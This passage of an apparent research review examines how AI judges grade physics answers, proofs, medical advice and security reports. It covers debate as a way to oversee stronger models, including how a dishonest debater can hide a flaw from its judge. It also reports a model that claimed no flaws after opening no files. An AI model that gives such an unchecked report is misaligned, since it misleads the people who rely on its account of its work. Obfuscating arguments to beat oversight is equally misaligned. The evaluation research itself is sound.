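In the physics study, false solutions more than doubled the models' error, and much of the increase was on correct answers. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the models' average errors were roughly 0.04 to 0.12 with no solution or the correct one, and about 0.29 to 0.60 with a false one. With a false solution, many correct answers got close to zero, and on five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

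When the models graded these answers without a solution, they gave most of them nearly full marks, so they often had enough knowledge of the physics to see that the solution was false. With the solution in front of them, their marks mainly reflected whether the two answers matched. This is partly because they were instructed to compare the answer with the solution and to be strict. The instructions allowed credit for a correct alternative method but didn't mention that the solution might be wrong.

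Lee and colleagues found the opposite problem in their test with swapped football players, as many judges wouldn't follow a false reference even when told to. The type of question may partly explain the difference. A model remembers who Gianluigi Buffon is but not the answer to a calculation about a swimming pool, so its memory conflicts less with the reference. The physics judges are also newer, and GPT-5 followed false references almost perfectly in Lee and colleagues' tests.

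When a criterion contains the answer, its verdicts depend much more on that answer than on the judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that with official answers in the rubric, the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, and replacing the whole panel with its cheapest members changed scores by 0.019 on average. Without the official answers, reliability collapsed and scores went up.

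Official answers to hard questions are often wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective.

### Right answers from wrong working

"The solution is correct" can mean that the final answer is right or that the reasoning is right. Even a correct reference answer only lets a grader check the final answer.

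*The Answer Is Not the Argument* assesses the final answer and the working separately. Three frontier models wrote numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions, 237 in all. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of them, two AI models did the same for all of them, and the lead author resolved the disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the working. Eight models, including one of the three that had written the solutions, then judged them by looking for the first false step, sometimes with the correct answer and sometimes without it.

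Giving the judges the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. The share of errors they caught rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong final answer, but fell by 8 points on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty working. With so few solutions in the second group, the true effect there could be zero. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8%, higher than the judges' average.

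The researchers then told seven of the judges that a flawed solution's wrong answer was the known correct one. The share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge working without an answer had found the exact false step, but in 98 of those cases the judge passed the solution when told its conclusion was right. Even Anthropic's Fable 5, the most accurate of the panel without an answer, went from flagging 83% of these flawed solutions to flagging 19%.

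Judges were also misled in the opposite direction. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a false "correct" answer, the share of those solutions that judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new objections, judges blamed a step in the middle of the working, so a judge that names a specific error may not have checked the solution.

Most of the errors in the 24 mixed cases were harmless, such as a slip that the model later repaired or a false side remark. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two cases. In one of them, the model had to count how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of the values were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14. A rubric's writer has to decide whether "the solution is correct" should fail an answer like that, or one with a harmless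 slip. Locating the errors is also hard for people. When the physicists and the AI labellers both found an error in a solution, they named the same step only about half the time.

### Grading proofs

A proof problem usually has no final answer to compare. The problem says what to prove, so every submission ends with the same correct conclusion, and only the argument can be wrong.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, created 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by planting errors in correct proofs. They chose errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. Expert annotators then graded the results from 0 to 7. The researchers used a weighted Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a seven-point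 gap counts 49 times as much as a one-point gap.

Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Given only the problem and the proof, no model agreed with the human grades above 0.53. Given a reference proof and the marking scheme as well, the models still stayed below 0.70, which some researchers treat as the minimum for automated scoring in education. The average gain from the extra material was only 0.06. Even with it, three of the four models examined in most detail were too generous under ordinary grading, by between 1.4 and 2.2 points out of 7. (Six problems are a narrow base, so small differences between models mean little.)

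The effect is weaker than in the physics study, and weaker than one might expect given that the planted errors correspond to lines in the scheme. A judge can spot a wrong number by comparing it with the reference, but a reference proof shows only one valid route, so the judge still has to follow the submitted argument and decide whether it holds. Some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, did worse with the extra material because they often couldn't follow the reference proof.

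Training helps models apply a grading scheme much more than it helps them grade without one. Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen models, which answered without a separate reasoning phase, on synthetic examples of graded proofs. With a reference and a scheme, agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the smaller model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the larger one. With neither, both models ended up below 0.1, so they had not acquired the mathematics needed to grade without a scheme.

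Some of the difficulty lies in how one asks for the grade. In Ospanov and colleagues' method, the model first writes a case for each of the eight possible grades. It then rates how fair those cases are, returning more often to grades that look promising or that it has rarely examined. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46, its best result under majority voting, to 0.63, so Gemini could detect more of what was wrong with these proofs than its ordinary grades reflected. But the method needs a reference proof and a marking scheme, which competitions supply but a referee reading a new theorem usually lacks.

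Other papers give the judge different materials. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes IMO-GradingBench, where the judge sorts solutions into correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. One published version of the judge's instructions includes the problem, the solution and definitions of the four grades, but no reference proof. Because a problem can have several good proofs, *RefGrader* (2025) collects many reference solutions, groups similar ones together, and grades each submission against the closest group. The reference solutions and the rubric each improved the grading significantly. But a submission with a new idea won't have a close match, so the judge has to work out on its own whether the proof is correct.

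### Checking a proof one step at a time

One reply is that a judge can check a proof it couldn't have found, because it can go through the proof line by line and answer a small question about each line.

In an invented example, a model has to prove that for positive whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a*² divides *b*², then *a* divides *b*. It writes:

1. Since *a*² divides *b*², there is a whole number *k* with *b*² = *ka*².
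2. Therefore *k* = (*b*/*a*)².
3. So *k* is a perfect square, and we can write *k* = *m*² for some positive whole number *m*.
4. Then *b*² = (*ma*)², so *b* = *ma*, and *a* divides *b*.

Every line is true, given the assumption, and so is the conclusion. A judge that checks only whether each line is true will pass the proof. But line 3 doesn't follow from line 2. A perfect square is the square of a whole number, and line 2 shows only that *k* is the square of *b*/*a*, which at this point could be a fraction. The proof assumes that *b*/*a* is whole, which is what it was supposed to show.

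To find this gap, a judge has to notice that a reason is missing and then decide whether it is too obvious to need stating. Trying numbers on a computer won't reveal the gap, because line 3 holds for every pair that satisfies the assumption. The missing reason is short: if a fraction in lowest terms has a denominator bigger than 1, so does its square, so the square can't be a whole number. Supplying that reason is nearly the whole problem, and a judge that can do it could have written the proof.

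Rewriting the criterion as "each step follows from the earlier ones" gives the right requirement, but how hard it is to check depends on the size of the steps, which is up to whoever writes the proof. A step introduced with "it is easy to see that" can leave out almost any amount of reasoning.

With longer arguments, even someone who knows that the conclusion is false may be unable to find the bad step. This matters for debate, a proposed method for supervising models that are more capable than their judge. Two models argue for opposite verdicts, and when one makes a false step, the other points to it, so the judge only has to examine that step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way this can fail, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with so many steps that the honest one can't locate the flaw, even when it is confident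 that there is one.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so the opponent knows that one of the million claims is false, but not which one. Each claim looks almost certain on its own, and the judge has no particular claim to examine. In this case the opponent could show the judge the test, but most disputes have no such shortcut.

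Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. If a dishonest prover has hidden a flaw so well that even it can't find the flaw, it has no obvious estimate to attack.

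They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't much change the verdict on the whole. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence may well be stable. An ordinary proof is a harder case because every step has to hold. If each of 100 independent steps is 99% likely instead of certain, the chance that they all hold falls to about 37%.

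### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can avoid the problem of step size by writing a proof in a formal language. Systems such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle contain a small program, called the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In a formal version of the four-line proof, the kernel would reject line 3 until the author proved that *b*/*a* is a whole number. This checking requires no mathematical insight, even for a proof that took years to find. For formal proofs, a grader can therefore check "the proof is correct" as mechanically as a word limit.

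The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the intended one. Formal languages have conventions that can mislead a careful reader. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, and a formula that is correct on paper can become a different claim. A formal statement can also contain assumptions that contradict each other. If someone accidentally assumes that a number is even, prime and greater than 2, the kernel will accept a proof of any claim about it, because no such number exists.

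Someone who understands the problem still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what it should. For an Olympiad problem this may take a few minutes, since the statement is only a few lines long. But a research result can rest on long chains of definitions, each of which also has to be right. Even then, the reader doesn't have to check the proof, which is usually the hardest part.

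Someone also has to write the formal proof. The 48 Olympiad solutions, like most proofs, are in ordinary mathematical prose, and if the kernel rejects a translation of one, the mistake may be the translator's. A translation can also pass even though the original proof has a gap. Anyone translating the four-line proof into Lean would have to supply the missing reason at line 3, and the kernel would then accept a complete proof that the original author never wrote.

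## "The diagnosis is correct": medical criteria

A judge needs medical knowledge to check a diagnosis, and sometimes a test result that nobody has yet. No program can check a diagnosis the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a formal proof.

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure tells a language model that he felt a sudden tearing pain in his chest an hour ago. The pain has since moved to his back, and his left arm feels weak. The model replies that he is probably having a heart attack and tells him to call an ambulance and chew an aspirin. A scan at the hospital shows an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Aspirin is common first aid for a heart attack, but it makes bleeding harder to stop, so it can be dangerous for someone with a dissection.

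| Criterion | True of this answer? | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| The answer advises emergency care | Yes | The text of the answer |
| The answer names aortic dissection as a possible cause | No | The text, because the criterion carries the answer |
| The answer tells the patient not to take aspirin | No | The text, because the criterion carries the answer |
| The diagnosis is correct | No | A clinician's knowledge, and the scan |
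| The treatment is appropriate | No | A clinician's knowledge, and the diagnosis |

As with the tenant's rubric, someone with the relevant knowledge had to write the criteria that a judge can check from the text alone. Even "advises emergency care" belongs in this rubric only because its writer recognised an emergency. The same advice would be wrong for a patient with a pulled muscle. If the criterion were "refers the patient appropriately", the judge would have to decide how urgent the case is.

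"The diagnosis is correct" can mean that the diagnosis was reasonable given what the man wrote, which an experienced clinician can judge. It can also mean that the man has the condition, which no clinician can tell from his message, because a heart attack and a dissection can feel alike.

Separate criteria for diagnosis and treatment aren't independent checks, because whether a treatment is appropriate depends on the diagnosis. A judge that wrongly accepts "heart attack" will probably accept aspirin as the treatment too, so one gap in its knowledge can produce two false passes.

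### What HealthBench asks its grader

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, mostly uses criteria that include the answer. Physicians from 60 countries helped to build it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. They wrote most of its 48,562 criteria each for a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

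HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria", general requirements that recur across conversations. According to AiNews, a consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians agreed that it was appropriate there. In total, 3,671 conversations have at least one. These criteria leave more to the judge. For example, one requires an answer to make an emergency referral clearly, without burying it in text. Finding the referral is easy, but the judge has to decide how much surrounding text is too much.

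Judges can differ widely on such questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judges to grade a model's answers before and after it was trained with rubrics. One judge was from the same family as the judge used in training, and the other was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before training, the first judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half of them.

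### How closely the grader matches physicians

OpenAI validated its grader, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a consensus criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones. A perfect grader would score 1, and a coin flip would score about 0.46 on these data. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 pairs, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

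*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* breaks the same comparison down by theme for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It averages the scores criterion by criterion, which gives physicians a slightly lower overall figure.

| Theme | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Global health | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Communication | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Context seeking | 0.61 | 0.64 |
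| Hedging | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Health data | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Complex responses | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| All criteria | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The grader scores close to the physicians on most themes but well below them on complex responses, where guessing could produce a score similar to the grader's. The physicians' scores are low throughout, so many of these criteria are hard for experts too.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied why physicians split on 22.5% of the pairs. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness between graders are not the main problem. The criterion being applied explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, and neither the wording of the text nor its medical specialty predicted much of it.

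Missing information had the clearest effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of pairs when the conversation left out something the user could have supplied or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no marked uncertainty. More complete conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

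Borgohain and Mariathas describe physician disagreement as a ceiling on the grader's score, but that ceiling is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. If two physicians each misjudged a random 13% of pairs, they would disagree on about 23%, which is close to the observed rate. A flawless grader would agree with each physician on 87% of pairs, compared with the physicians' 77% agreement with each other. So a grader that only equals the physicians' agreement with each other is about as reliable as one physician and could still improve.

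The validation also leaves out most of the criteria the grader applies. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written search summaries on 41,180 criteria because their coders had no clinical expertise. About 85% of those criteria were specific to one conversation, and the physician verdicts cover only the consensus criteria. The conversation-specific criteria may well be easier to apply, since they usually include the answer, but GPT-4.1's published score doesn't measure that.

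### Newer graders and newer benchmarks

The best evidence on conversation-specific criteria is *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Pairs of physicians judged a model's answers on the adapted criteria and agreed on 75.6% of verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.51). Even with criteria written for a single case, the experts disagreed on about a quarter of them.

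Nine model grader configurations scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, and the physicians scored 0.756. The comparison favors the models because the team scored the models against verdicts settled after review, but scored the physicians against each other. If the physicians' errors were independent, each physician would match a correct answer key about 86% of the time. The best graders may therefore be about as reliable as one physician.

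Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, got the top score with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. This fits Tkachenko and colleagues' finding that larger judges had little advantage on ProfBench. Reasoning didn't improve the score of any model tested with and without it, although it had greatly helped DeepSeek-V3.2 to mark physics answers without a solution.

Judges have also done well on a Chinese benchmark. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 models, and each group made 82,500 decisions. The benchmark's judge model had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other.

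More specific criteria can raise agreement with clinicians. *RubricsTree* (2026) evaluates personal health assistants with a tree of small yes-or-no criteria. These criteria reached a kappa of 0.787 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for broad principles already in industrial use. The gain may come as much from the knowledge contained in the specific criteria as from splitting the evaluation into small checks.

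Other recent benchmarks move closer to clinical work. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI launched in April 2026, uses conversations written by physicians and several levels of physician scoring, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). It has 525 cases. PhysicianBench tests agents that work in electronic health records. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes both benchmarks, describes its 670 checkpoints as a mix of program checks of the record's state and rubric criteria for reasoning and documentation. A program can confirm that an agent ordered a scan, but to check that it was the right scan, the program needs the expected order from someone who knows the case.

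### When the physicians' answer is wrong

When a criterion states the answer, its accuracy depends on the physicians who wrote it. Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, apparently because several physicians had written criteria without reconciling them.

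Whether a criterion is right can also depend on the country. One conversation was about sudden chest pain, and its rubric, which came from Brazil, required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised answers that didn't suggest taking aspirin. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the correct number in Japan, and scored 0.51 under the translated rubric but 0.84 under the Japanese one. Across 18 models, none of the 54 answers met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, while 48 met the Japanese version.

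The aspirin penalty would be harmful in the invented case because it would favour the most dangerous sentence in the model's reply. A judge would notice this only if they suspected a dissection.

Hisada and colleagues also measured how often such changes matter by grading identical answers under the translated and the adapted rubrics. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they regraded unchanged criteria. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so most of these errors would not have been visible on a leaderboard.

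### Predicting the verdict without the answer

A judge that agrees with physicians fairly often may still not be checking the answer closely. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and it graded four other small models' answers to HealthBench questions.

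On criteria held out from training, the classifier's balanced accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers. The classifier also did better than guessing on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions outside medicine.

This result alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. Almost any model will tell a patient with chest pain to seek help, and very few will recommend a double dose of warfarin. A classifier that learns such patterns from the wording of the criteria will often predict the verdicts of even a careful judge. Physicians' verdicts also depend partly on the criterion, as the 15.8% figure from Borgohain and Mariathas shows. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would show how much predictability to expect from judges who do read the answers.

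In one of their more direct tests, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both answers right in 186 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 219, and got both wrong in 88. About 60% of its individual verdicts were correct. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them by hand. Even so, this judge was clearly poor at checking answers.

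In the other test, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed only 16.8% of the time for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", so a careful judge could mark both as unmet. In nearly all the cases where the verdict didn't reverse, both versions of the criterion were marked unmet.

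The direct tests are therefore better evidence for the worry about small judges than the classifier is. They don't show that current graders have the same weakness. This judge might have been working from the criterion alone, but the models that Hisada and colleagues tested agreed with physicians far too often to have been doing that.

### Benchmarks with a confirmed diagnosis

The easiest way to make "the diagnosis is correct" checkable is to use old cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes conference cases from Massachusetts General Hospital as diagnostic puzzles. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as generally ending in a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology, the laboratory study of tissue. The researchers removed the diagnosis and the expert discussion before showing the cases to a model.

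*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, turns 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive benchmark. A doctor or a model starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate model has the case file and reveals findings only on request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't include, this model invents a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

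The judge, OpenAI's o3, receives the case file and the confirmed diagnosis. It rates the proposed diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as correct. A 4 means that the diagnosis identifies the core disease but misses a detail that would leave treatment largely unchanged. A 3 means that the diagnosis is in the right general category but has an error serious enough to change further tests or the patient's outlook.

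Physicians' grades agreed closely with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.87 on 56 diagnoses by human doctors and 0.70 on 56 by Microsoft's system. They disagreed five times in all, and in four of those cases the physicians thought the judge was too strict.

Making these diagnoses was much harder than checking them. Twenty-one experienced generalists, working without search engines or colleagues, got only 19.9% right. A judge that has the correct diagnosis doesn't have to weigh the patient's symptoms. It still needs some medical knowledge to decide whether two names describe the same disease, or whether a missing detail would change the treatment. This is easy in the invented case, because "heart attack" and "aortic dissection" are plainly different conditions.

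However, these cases are a poor sample of patients. Nobody in the benchmark is healthy or has a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often a system diagnoses disease in people who have none. Their benchmark also scores only the diagnosis and the cost of the tests, not the treatment.

### Before and after the evidence arrives

When the man with chest pain writes to the model, there is no scan or confirmed diagnosis, and no physician-written rubric, because no physician has seen his message. Someone, or some model, must suspect aortic dissection before a criterion can name it. A judge monitoring live conversations therefore has to rely on general criteria, such as "refers the patient appropriately", or write specific ones itself. Either way, it needs the medical knowledge that HealthBench's physicians supplied in advance.

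A general criterion can at least be based on what is knowable at the time. Checking "The answer mentions the dangerous conditions that fit these symptoms" takes a clinician but not a scan. It is also a fairer way to grade. If 10 of 100 patients with such symptoms have a dissection, advice to get an urgent scan because of that risk is sound for all 100, including the 90 who have something else.

Later evidence can settle what the man has. A scan may do so within hours, a tissue sample may take days, and some diagnoses become clear only after months of follow-up. Once the diagnosis is known, a grader can score both the model's answer and the judge's original verdict. This is a stronger test of the judge than comparing it with physicians who read the same message, because the judge and the physicians may all have made the same mistake.

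But the evidence won't be available for everyone. If the model had told the man to rest, he might never have had a scan, and his case would be missing from the results. Cases in which a model wrongly reassured someone are especially likely to be missing, which would make the model look safer than it is. To avoid this, researchers would have to follow up all users, or a random sample of them, whatever advice they received.

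Pathology also involves judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases with abnormal cells. In another study, pathologists who reread such borderline samples agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. For these conditions, a "confirmed" diagnosis may need several readers.

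Treatment is even harder to judge from outcomes. Follow-up shows what happened after the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened after another. The man might survive despite taking the aspirin, but his survival wouldn't make the advice appropriate. To learn whether a treatment works, researchers must compare groups of similar patients, ideally assigned at random. A rubric writer can then put the finding into a criterion, which the judge can apply to the next patient without waiting for the outcome.

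## "The security analysis is complete": looking for what is missing

A criterion about completeness requires the judge to look for what the answer leaves out, with nothing in the text to indicate where to look. A wrong diagnosis or a false step in a proof is at least on the page, where the judge can examine it.

Suppose a model reviews a program for security flaws and reports five. A judge can confirm that the five are real by reproducing each one on a test copy of the program. Someone can prove the report incomplete just by naming a sixth flaw, which the judge can confirm in the same way. But if the report is complete, nobody can prove that with a similar piece of evidence. As with the tenant's deadlines, the judge has to make its own list, here by searching the program again.

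A second search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a report is complete unless the searcher is good at finding omissions. Suppose half of all reports omit one flaw and the rest are complete, and the judge finds any given flaw half the time and never raises a false alarm. If this judge finds nothing, the chance that the report is complete rises from 50% to only 67%. A judge that finds 90% of flaws would raise it to 91%. The check is also less reliable when a report omits fewer flaws. The first judge will find at least one omission about 97% of the time if there are five, but only half the time if there is one.

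Some completeness criteria are easy to check because the list of things to cover is short and known. Anyone can check "The report covers all four servers" by counting. A formal proof can sometimes establish that a program has no flaws of a precisely defined kind, but someone still has to decide which kinds to rule out.

Language models can be poor at noticing gaps, even with the full list in view. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A short computer program could do this perfectly. When the documents were proposed changes to code, the best model scored 40.0% on F1, a measure that penalises both overlooked lines and lines wrongly listed as missing. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, all three models they tested scored at least 86%. They suspect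 that a gap gives the model's attention mechanism nothing to attend to, and putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. But the result is a reason to ask about each expected item separately, since a question like "Does the report mention the missing log?" gives the judge something specific to look for.

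### Reports with a finding left out

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle omissions in security reports. They made up 12 cloud accounts, which companies rent to store files and run programs, and wrote an inventory of each account's settings. Each inventory includes two planted weaknesses and several minor points that a report may leave out. One account leaves a folder of payroll files open to the public and keeps no log of who reads it.

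Each account has two correct reports, which mention both planted weaknesses, and four flawed ones. One flawed report leaves out a planted weakness. In the payroll case, it describes the open folder but not the missing log. The other three invent a weakness, attach one to the wrong part of the account, or exaggerate what an attacker could do.

Three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, judged each report with the inventory alongside it. They either gave an overall verdict or answered a list of yes-or-no checks, in which case a report had to meet every check to pass.

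| What the judge received | Correct reports passed | Reports missing a planted weakness passed |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall verdict | 100% | Haiku 83.3%, Sonnet 100%, Opus 75.0% |
| Six hand-written checks per account | 95.8% to 100% | 0% |
| Twelve checks per account, written by Opus | 0% to 4.2% | 0% (Sonnet) |

When the judges gave an overall verdict, they passed most of the incomplete reports, even though the inventory they were given listed the missing weakness. The judges were asked only whether the report was correct, not whether it was complete, which probably explains part of this. In another condition, they rated completeness and two other qualities from 1 to 5. Sonnet then never gave an incomplete report full marks, but it also withheld full marks from 44% of the correct reports.

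The hand-written checks worked because the judge didn't have to look for omissions. One check for the payroll account is whether the report states that logging is disabled there, so the judge only has to look for that statement. The researcher who wrote the checks knew each account's weaknesses, and putting them in the checks is the same repair as printing the 30 invoice totals in the rubric.

Hand-written checks cover only the omissions that their writer foresees. Asgari and colleagues added one more real weakness to each inventory without showing it to anyone who wrote or revised a rubric, so a report that had been correct now left something out. All three judges, using the hand-written checks, passed all 12 of these reports.

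The checks written by Opus had the opposite problem and rejected correct reports. Opus had the inventories but didn't know which findings a report had to contain, so it also required advice on fixing each problem and mentions of minor settings. Nearly every check that failed a correct report required something outside the task. A writer who doesn't know which findings matter can guard against omissions by requiring everything, but then almost no correct report will pass.

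Opus wrote a much better rubric after seeing 36 reports labelled only "pass" or "fail". It dropped most of the unnecessary demands and added an open check for whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory. With Sonnet as the judge, the new rubric passed 83.3% of correct reports and caught all 12 omissions that the hand-written checks had missed.

So a judge can apply an openly worded completeness criterion, at least when it has an inventory to work from. The inventory for the payroll account, including the added weakness, is seven lines long, and the judge only has to decide which lines describe a weakness and whether the report mentions them. A judge of a real security review has the program or the network itself, and no such list. The inventory probably also explains why the three judges gave such similar results with the same checks. Asgari and colleagues conclude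 that the rubric matters much more than the judge, but that may not hold where the judge has to find the weaknesses itself. (All three judges also come from one company, and each percentage rests on only 12 to 36 reports, though the main differences are far too large to be chance.)

The open check was also easy to lose. When the researchers asked Opus to review its rubric for ambiguity and gaps, it deleted the check for nearly every account, and in one note it called the check "vague". After four rounds of review, the rubric caught 25.0% of the unforeseen omissions in one run and 8.3% in another. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a closed list of the items it expected, which also caught 25.0%. Neither model had seen the hidden weaknesses, so neither could tell that the vague wording let the check catch them.

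### How much model reviewers miss

Without an inventory, a judge can check completeness only by reviewing the code or system itself. Recent tests suggest that models miss a large share of the flaws when they do such reviews.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on flaws that their employer, Airbnb, had found and fixed in its own code. In 40 cases the model reviewed the code change that had introduced the flaw, and in 49 it searched the code as it stood just before the fix. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws in the code changes and 61% of those in the full code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and 71%, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18% and 37%. With so few cases, most of the differences between models could be due to chance, but every model missed more than a quarter of the known flaws in each task.

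Some of these misses happened because the model didn't look. On 12 of the 40 code changes, Opus 4.7 reported no flaws without opening any files. A judge can't tell from a report of "no issues found" whether the model searched for an hour or not at all, so the judge also needs the record of what the model did.

Results are similar for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners, contains 120 flaws found in past audits. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of models and tools on it, and the best found 47.5% of the flaws. On 22 newer contracts that attackers exploited after the models' release, the best result was 65%. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reports that agents sometimes stop after finding one issue instead of auditing everything.

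*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) measured this tendency by varying the number of flaws in a file. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one flaw each, but only 39% in files that contained nine. Almost all the flaws it reported were real. A judge that only checked whether the reported flaws were real would have found almost nothing wrong with the reports on the nine-flaw files, even though they missed more than half of the flaws on average.

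In ordinary code review, too, a system can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. On *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where each case has one known defect, the best systems caught about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compared eight models with human reviewers, and no model found more than 31% of the issues the humans had raised.

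All of these figures measure reviewers against lists of known flaws, and those lists are incomplete. Airbnb's list contains only flaws that somebody found, reported and confirmed. In one case that counted as a miss, Sonnet 4.6 overlooked the listed flaw but reported eight other problems in the same service, any of which could be genuine. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) inspected 50 top-ranked findings from its tool and judged 37 to be real vulnerabilities, of which 23 were on its list of known flaws and 14 were new.

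Lists can also include flaws that aren't real. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells contract audits, reviewed EVMbench and says that at least four of the flaws labelled high severity can't be exploited in practice. A grader using a rubric built from that list would mark a report incomplete for omitting a flaw that doesn't exist.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two independent reviewers make it possible to estimate how many flaws a program contains without a full list. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes the use of this method in software inspection, with two reviewers in place of the two catches.

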